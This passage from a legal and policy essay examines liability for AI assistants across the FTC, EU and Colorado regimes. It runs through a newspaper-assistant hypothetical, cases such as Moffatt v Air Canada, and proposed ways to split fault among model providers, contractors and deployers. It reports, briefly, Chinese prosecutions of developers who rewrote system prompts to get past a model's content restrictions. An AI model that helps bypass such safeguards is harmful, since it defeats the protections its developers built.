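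The comparison with reviews works poorly for white-labelled products. Purnell and Thierer cite the Washington Post's test, which covered six chatbots that its journalists had a reason to examine, but nobody reviews a regional newspaper's question box. The FTC's existing policy also advises caution about suing over cheap, frequently used products that buyers can easily evaluate, since the market tends to punish false claims about them. Sayyed concedes that some AI answers are harder for users to evaluate than others. Users can judge a recipe by cooking it, but they may never notice that an answer about rents leaves out an argument.

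The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations dispute the FTC's evidence. They point out that the agency cites no case in which a company's compliance with civil rights or state AI law deceived a consumer, and that many surveys find that people distrust AI. They also object that "unexpected objective" has no clear meaning. Companies might drop protections against discrimination for fear that the FTC would call them a hidden agenda.

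A good answer to part of this objection is that a company can obey a state's anti-discrimination law and tell users that it does so. Sayyed concludes from this that no firm has to choose between the two regimes. The lack of complaints is also weak evidence that nobody was deceived, because hidden slants are hard to notice. In the 2023 writing experiment, only 30% of the participants whose views the assistant contradicted found its suggestions unbalanced. But the researchers had planted the assistant's opinion, so the experiment does not show that complying with civil rights law produces a slant. The organisations are right that the FTC has little evidence that it does. According to Sayyed, the FTC's main evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one news report about an employee's remarks.

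Sayyed also criticises the choice of examples, which all concern left-wing aims such as "equity". The exemptions for safety and cybersecurity come with no analysis of what consumers expect. A neutral version of the rule would treat Gab's instructions to Arya the same way as a progressive company's instructions to its assistant.

ZwillGen objects on technical grounds to the FTC's assumption that a model has an accurate default from which developers steer it away. An untrained or half-trained model is neither accurate nor neutral, and fine-tuning and system prompts are part of making it useful. The firm asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford, and neither list is the correct default.

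For a downstream product, though, the unmodified base model can serve as a baseline. A difference from it would show only that something had changed, while the FTC's test requires that the answers have become worse.

ZwillGen would rather have the FTC ask what a company claims about its system and whether it has evidence, as the agency already does in other cases. This could give deployers a reason to test their systems. If the Courier wanted to advertise balanced answers on housing, it would first need evidence of balance, provided the claim was specific enough to check. It would not need that evidence if it made no such claim.

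### What federal buyers can ask

The American government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, and the digital-rights groups accept that it may generally choose what speech to buy. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, on "woke AI", and the budget office's memorandum M-26-04 of that December require language models bought by federal agencies to be ideologically neutral and truth-seeking, which includes being historically accurate and acknowledging uncertainty. Contracts must include both conditions, and a vendor that breaches them and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for its system to be removed.

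At a minimum, agencies must obtain four kinds of material:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the product was made and tested;
- guidance for users;
- a way for users to report bad outputs.

Resellers, which sell another firm's model, and integrators, which build one into a larger system, must supply the minimum set but need to describe their own changes only if the agency asks. An agency that doesn't ask could receive complete documents about the original model and learn nothing about how a reseller changed it.

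The neutrality condition also concerns judgments that a developer builds in on purpose, so an integrator that fine-tuned a model on reports without noticing they were one-sided might still comply. The executive order lets agencies accept disclosure of the system prompt as a way for vendors to be open about ideological judgments. These rules apply to the Courier only if it sells its assistant to a federal agency.

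### Colorado and other states

Colorado's AI Act, which the FTC singles out, has little to do with political opinions. The original 2024 law would have required companies to take care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Colorado replaced most of it with Senate Bill 26-189, which became law on May 14, 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new version drops that general duty and mainly requires companies to give people notices, explanations and a chance to correct their data or have a human review the decision.

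The FTC objects that companies could still be liable when their customers' use of AI leads to discriminatory outcomes, and that they may alter outputs for fear of this. It considers a law that imposes this liability preempted, meaning overridden by federal law, to the extent that the two conflict. Courts decide whether a law is preempted, and Sayyed expects them to give little weight to an opinion in a non-binding statement, especially when a company can satisfy both laws by disclosing what it does.

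Neither version of Colorado's law would cover the Courier's assistant, because it discusses rent policy with readers but does not decide who gets a flat. A landlord that used the same base model to rank applicants would have legal duties concerning those applicants from January, even if its system never expressed a political view.

Other state and city laws also focus on decisions about individuals. The ACLU lists laws in Alabama and Florida that let people opt out of some automated processing, and a New York City law that requires audits of automated hiring tools. The New York City law shows that legislators can make companies pay for regular bias tests, but those tests measure differences in hiring rates between groups. A California law in force since 2019 comes closer to covering opinion influence. It prohibits using a bot to influence someone's vote while intending to mislead them about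 whether it is artificial, so a clearly labelled assistant can argue for one side without violating it.

### Duties by company and layer

The table shows the legal requirements in early December 2026 for an assistant that is not part of a platform or search engine designated under the Digital Services Act. In the everyday sense used here, a "provider" is the company that trained the base model, and a "deployer" is a company, like the Courier, that built a product on it.

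| Layer | Provider's duties | Deployer's duties | Who must test for opinion influence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | EU: document the model; evaluate it if it poses systemic risk | None specific to this layer | Only providers of systemic-risk models, for large-scale manipulation under the code they signed |
| Fine-tuning | None for a customer's changes | EU: model documentation above one third of the original compute. US: answer if a federal buyer asks | No one |
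| System prompt | US: answer if a federal buyer asks | US: answer if a federal buyer asks | No one |
| Retrieved sources and memory | None for a customer's archive | EU: data-protection rules for stored facts about readers | No one |
| Interface | None for a customer's page | EU: make clear that readers are dealing with an AI | No one |
| Finished product | EU: no harmful manipulation. US: no deceptive claims | The same; in the EU, high-risk duties from December 2027 if the product is intended to sway votes | No one, though a US company that advertises balance may need evidence |

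## Proposals for dividing liability

Neither European nor American law requires the Courier to test its assistant for political slant. The newspaper might test it anyway if it expected to pay for damage caused by bad answers. Whether it would have to pay depends on which kinds of damage courts recognise and how they divide liability among the companies involved in producing an answer.

### Why a changed opinion seldom leads to damages

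Suppose the assistant makes four mistakes in one week. It falsely tells readers that a court once fined a mayoral candidate for renting out unsafe flats. It promises a subscriber a refund the newspaper does not offer. It advises a tenant to treat mould with a mixture of bleach and vinegar, which gives off a poisonous gas. It gives another tenant a one-sided account of rent caps, and she then turns against them.

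The candidate can sue for defamation, because the law protects reputations against false statements. The subscriber may have lost money by relying on what the newspaper's assistant told him, and the tenant who breathed the gas has a physical injury. The tenant who changed her mind has no comparable loss, and she may be happy with her new opinion. If the council rejects the cap and her rent goes up, she loses money, but only because of how the councillors voted.

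She would also struggle to prove that the assistant changed her mind. In the 2023 writing experiment, 45% of people with the favourable assistant approved of social media afterwards, compared with 35% of unaided writers. If the assistant pushed nobody the other way, it accounts for 10 of every 45 favourable opinions, or 22%. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. On these figures alone, all 45 would lose their cases, even though the assistant had influenced 10 of them.

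Damages are therefore a poor remedy for slant alone. They become relevant when a slanted answer also contains a statement that injures somebody, like the one about the candidate.

### What the new European directive covers

Under product liability law, a company pays for damage from a defective product even if the company was not careless. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), extends this rule to software. It applies to products that companies first market or put into service after December 8, 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers earlier ones. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the new rules cover apps, software and AI systems in Germany from December 9, 2026.

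The directive covers only these kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work.

The recitals, or explanatory paragraphs, at the start of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) add that pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. Of the four people in the example, only the tenant who breathed the gas clearly suffered a kind of damage the directive covers. The subscriber and the candidate must rely on national law, which the directive leaves in place.

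Even the injured tenant could have difficulty, because the recitals class AI systems as products but exclude information, such as the content of media files and e-books. Software produced the advice about bleach, but it hurt her only because she read it and followed it. Her lawyer would argue that a program that gives such instructions lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. The Courier would reply that she is suing over the content of a text. The directive does not clearly settle this dispute. Telling readers to check all advice would not necessarily protect the Courier from liability, since under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

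If the tenant can overcome that objection, she can choose which company to sue. Anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their own name on it counts as one. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this rule to white-labelled agents and concludes that a company selling one under its brand is liable without fault for injury to people, but not for lost money. The Courier would be the assistant's manufacturer, and the base model would be a component. A component's maker is also liable if the component was defective and made the whole product defective. The tenant could then collect the full sum from either company and leave them to divide the cost between themselves.

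A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or from the manufacturer's instructions. A provider would use this defence if its model recommended bleach and vinegar only under the Courier's prompt.

Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product already on the market, outside the original manufacturer's control, becomes a manufacturer itself. Where product-safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. The company can escape liability by proving that the defect lay in a part it had not affected. This would be hard to prove after fine-tuning, which can shift a model's answers on subjects far from the fine-tuning data.

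"Control" here includes modifications that the original manufacturer only authorises or consents to. If the Courier fine-tuned the model through the provider's own API, the provider probably consented, and would find it harder to argue that the defect arose after the model left its control. A provider whose customer downloaded the weights and trained them privately could argue this more easily, though a court might treat a licence to modify as consent. If someone released the model free and open-source outside any commercial activity, the directive does not apply to them, and the Courier alone would be liable for the component.

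The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works internally.

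None of this helps someone whose loss is not on the list. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal. The European Parliament's centrist groups disagree about reviving such rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

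### Who has answered for a chatbot in court

Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt wrong information about bereavement fares when he was booking a flight to his grandmother's funeral. The airline refused him a refund, so he took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. In its 2024 ruling, the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (Sookman, 2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

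The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. According to the law firm Lerners, Moffatt had to establish a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence, his reliance on the statement, and a resulting loss. The Courier's subscriber could follow the same steps, but the tenant who turned against the rent cap would be unable to show a resulting loss.

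The case is a weak guide to dividing liability because Moffatt claimed only against the airline. The tribunal had no reason to ask who built the chatbot or whether a supplier should bear part of the loss. It is also a small claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind other courts.

Chinese courts have looked more closely at what a deployer did to someone else's model. In Shanghai, two people behind the companion app Alien Chat connected it to a foreign language model and wrote and revised system prompts to get past the model's restrictions on sexual content. 扬子晚报's *"国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案"二审宣判* (2026) reports the trial court's findings that the app had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom paid, and took in 3.63 million yuan in membership fees. Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classed 3,618 of them as obscene. In September 2025 the court sentenced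 one defendant to four years in prison and the other to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit.

In its final judgment on December 3, 2026, the appeal court kept both sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene material, according to 刘 (2026), *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*. Prosecutors had charged the defendants with disseminating the material, but the trial court convicted them of producing it, partly because of the prompts. The dispute was over whether someone who writes a prompt produces the text that a model then generates, or only passes it on.

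A court in Yuyao, in eastern China, also considered the users' role. The six defendants had rewritten system prompts and used other techniques to make a model produce obscene chats and images. They argued that users had picked the characters and typed the requests. As 法治日报 reports in *"训练"AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), the court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. It imposed prison terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and nobody appealed.

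Lin and colleagues read the Shanghai trial judgment too broadly when they conclude that it makes whoever controls the system prompt legally responsible. Both Chinese cases were criminal prosecutions of people who deliberately broke a model's safeguards for money. They offer little guidance on a deployer whose ordinary prompt has an unexpected effect, or on how a deployer and supplier should share the cost of compensation.

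An American case shows that claims can also proceed against companies further up the chain. After a 14-year-old died by suicide, his mother sued Character Technologies, whose chatbot he had been talking to. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) recounts that Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology knowing the risks. The court decided only which claims could go forward and did not find Google liable.

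### One false statement, three companies

The false claim about the candidate is a good test for the proposals because it can arise even when no single part is faulty. Suppose a contractor fine-tuned the provider's model on the Courier's archive, and the newspaper then wrote the prompt. The model learned from stories in the archive about the candidate and about a landlord with the same surname, whom a court really had fined. The prompt calls for short, direct answers based on the paper's reporting, which leads the assistant to confuse the two men.

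Investigators run the four-version comparison, with 500 questions about the candidate for each version. The finished assistant makes the false claim in 60 answers. The other three versions never make it. A court awards the candidate $100,000. (In the United States he would first have to prove that the publisher knew the claim was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Assume that he has.)

Causation alone cannot divide liability here. Removing either the prompt or the fine-tuning makes the claim disappear, so each accounts for all 60 answers. The comparison also cannot establish the provider's part, because all four versions use the same base model. A different model might have distinguished the two men. To find out, the investigators would need four more versions built on another model.

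### Liability by control, or by cheapest prevention

Hilbert proposes that responsibility should follow each company's decisions. The stages are choosing what a model optimises for, training it, deploying it with a prompt and safeguards, typing a request, and monitoring for harm afterwards. At each stage, a court would establish what the party intended, whether its choices foreseeably caused the harm, and how large its share of responsibility is. The more specifically a party aimed at the harmful output, the more it pays. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a vast number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the sides and their weighting, though not the result of any particular throw, and it can be liable for a risk it knew or should have known about.

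In the candidate's case, nobody intended the false sentence. The Courier chose the archive, the prompt and whether to answer questions about an election, so a court might give it the largest share of liability. The contractor chose how to train the model on material about two men with the same surname. The provider made a general model that can mistake one person for another. But Hilbert offers no formula for turning these contributions into percentages, and accepts that each party should be liable for the whole where contributions cannot be separated. They cannot be separated here, so the control rule leads to joint liability.

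This rule also gives companies less reason to audit the combined product. If each is liable only for its own layer, each will test that layer alone and find nothing. The rule works better if courts treat combining the parts as a separate decision, which the Courier controlled. Courts would need dated records of who wrote, trained and approved each part. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls for such records to be in place before any dispute, and proposes a register that ties each AI system to an identified legal person.

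Economists of law, following Guido Calabresi, have long argued that the party able to avoid an accident most cheaply should pay for it, because that party will then take the precaution. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI supply chains. It would allocate responsibility by contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, with the company that uses the AI remaining primarily responsible. However, the paper is about duties to regulators, and Microsoft, itself a large supplier, helped fund the work.

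Who can prevent a fault most cheaply depends on how many products share it. Suppose the Courier could have caught the error by spending $2,000 to test its product with questions about every local candidate, while the provider could have spent $1 million making its model better at telling people apart. If only the Courier's product has the fault, the newspaper should pay. If 10,000 customers' products have it, testing each one separately would cost $20 million, so the provider could prevent it more cheaply. A court would need to know what each precaution costs, how well it works and how many other products have the same fault. The provider is best placed to know how many products are affected, but it has no incentive to disclose this.

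Once a court has decided which company can prevent the harm most cheaply, that company has a strong reason to audit and the others have almost none. Until then, each company may hope that the court will pick another.

### Everyone liable unless they prove otherwise

Hilbert suggests Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste sites, as a different model for harms with many contributors. In Hilbert's summary, each contributor is liable for its share unless it shows otherwise. American courts have often gone further and let the government recover the whole cost from one polluter unless that polluter proves the damage can be divided.

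This helps the candidate, who can sue all three companies without knowing how the assistant works. The companies have to produce the evidence. The provider shows that its base model never made the claim in 500 answers. The contractor shows the same for the fine-tuned model with a neutral prompt, and the Courier shows it for the original model with the Courier's prompt. If the court accepts this as proof of innocence, none of them is liable and the candidate gets no compensation.

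The court would instead have to require a company to prove that the false claim would have appeared even without its contribution. Neither the Courier nor the contractor could prove this, because removing either one's work removes the claim. They might pay $50,000 each. If tests on another base model showed that the provider's contribution was also necessary, three equal shares would be about $33,000 each. Because of sampling error, a model that makes no false claim in 500 answers could still make one in up to about 0.6% of answers, so a company needs a large test to prove its innocence.

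This rule gives all three companies a reason to keep old versions, save logs and test the combined product. But they may have to pay for faults they could not have seen. The contractor might not have known the newspaper's prompt, and a provider that publishes its weights cannot watch what people build with them. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for companies that deploy AI agents could deter useful deployments if the companies cannot practically manage or insure the risk. Large providers might refuse small customers or insist on seeing their audits.

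### Contracts and compensation funds

Companies can also divide the loss themselves through an indemnity clause, in which one company promises to cover another's losses from a specified cause. With such a clause, the Courier would pay the candidate and then recover some or all of the $100,000 from the contractor or the provider.

An ordinary liability clause might fail when the training and the prompt cause harm together. If the contractor has promised to cover losses from faulty training and the newspaper bears losses from its own prompt, each can blame the other's part. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) recommends a clause that settles in advance who is liable when harm results from the interaction of components. It also recommends that contracts specify who corrects which fault, by when and at whose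 expense. The companies could then use the contract and the test results to determine who pays, without arguing over blame.

Bargaining power may determine what the contract contains. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be expensive to move to another. A regional newspaper in that position may have to accept whatever terms the provider offers. An indemnity from a small contractor is also worth no more than the contractor's assets and insurance.

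The European directive limits such agreements for the damage it covers. A company cannot use a contract to reduce what it owes the injured person, though a company that has paid can seek reimbursement from the other liable companies under national law. A small software firm may negotiate an exemption from such reimbursement claims, so the Courier could agree not to make one against the contractor if the contractor were small enough when it delivered its component. This would protect a firm that one lawsuit might ruin, but it would also weaken the contractor's reason to test its work.

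A compensation fund pays victims without deciding which company was at fault. Hilbert's examples are the American vaccine programme, funded by an excise tax on each dose, and the pooled insurance of nuclear operators. Hilbert notes that about 60% of the vaccine awards come from settlements, without an official ruling that the vaccine caused the harm. For damage within its scope, the European directive lets member states compensate victims through such schemes when nobody can be held liable or the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without public money.

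A levy of one cent per thousand AI answers would raise $100,000 from ten billion answers, enough to pay the candidate's award. He would have to prove that the assistant made the statement, that it was false and that it harmed him, but not which layer produced it. This would help most if the provider had withdrawn the base model and nobody could repeat the four-version comparison.

A flat levy, though, costs a company the same whether or not it tests its product. The levy could rise for companies whose products cause repeated claims, as an insurance premium does, but then someone would again have to work out which company was responsible for each claim. The fund's officials would also have to rule on which statements about candidates are false, perhaps during a campaign. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish compensating for a harm from stopping it and from correcting it. Before polling day,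 the candidate would probably rather have the Courier switch off the answer and publish a correction than receive money.

| Rule | Who pays the $100,000 | Who gains a reason to audit | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the layer | Mainly the Courier; jointly with the others if the shares cannot be separated | Each company for its own layer; the Courier for the combination if courts count it | Records of who decided what, and what they could foresee |
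| Cheapest prevention | The Courier if the fault is local, the provider if it is widespread | The company that expects courts to choose it | Cost and effect of precautions; number of products with the fault |
| All liable unless they prove a smaller share | The Courier and the contractor, and possibly the provider | All three | Tests with each contribution removed |
| Indemnity | The Courier first, then whoever promised to cover it | Whoever bears the final loss | The contract, and proof that its conditions are met |
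| Fund | Every company that pays the levy | Nobody, unless the levy varies with past claims | The statement, its falsity and the damage |

### Do deployers control what they deploy?

Three of these rules make the Courier initially liable for much of the cost, on the assumption that a company controls the product it offers. Sharma and Molamohammadi examined that assumption for AI hiring tools, where the law has long held employers responsible for discrimination. They reviewed research on such tools, the EU AI Act, New York City's audit law and Colorado's original AI Act, and found that employers are held responsible for systems they did not develop and often cannot inspect. A typical system may combine one vendor's résumé reader with another's ranking program and a pass mark set by the employer. Each part may look fair on its own even though the whole system discriminates, just as each of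 the Courier's layers passed its own test.

New York's law places all the duties on employers, who must publish yearly bias audits, while vendors can decline to take part by citing trade secrets. In one study that Sharma and Molamohammadi cite, only 5% of employers had posted the required reports. This division of duties may not be the only cause, since some employers' tools may fall outside the law's definition. Another study examined 116 audits and found missing demographic data and opaque methods.

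Sharma and Molamohammadi go further, arguing that even if all the companies cooperated, none could see enough to audit the combined system. Their study is a review and tested no system. The claim is too strong for an assistant like the Courier's, because anyone can question the finished product and cooperating companies could run all four versions. Their evidence better supports a narrower conclusion, that the employer has the legal duty to correct a biased system while the vendor has the technical means and may have no obligation to help. Similarly, the newspaper can discover the false claim and take the assistant offline the same afternoon, but if the fault is in the weights, it may need the contractor or the provider to correct it.

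One reason to let victims claim from the deployer first is that it can detect a fault and stop it. This holds only if the deployer can then obtain evidence and money from its suppliers. American courts have also begun to let victims sue a supplier directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of screening software had acted as the employers' agent. Blycha and colleagues note that the court only allowed the claim to proceed, although Hilbert describes the decision as a finding of liability.

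Both routes depend on evidence that may no longer exist. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that vendors may not keep old versions of their models and that employers may not record their settings. The European directive penalises a defendant that withholds evidence, but the defendant must disclose only evidence at its disposal, so a company that kept no records has little to disclose. Missing logs create a presumption of defect only if another law required the product to have them, and the AI Act's logging duties do not apply to an assistant that answers questions about rents.
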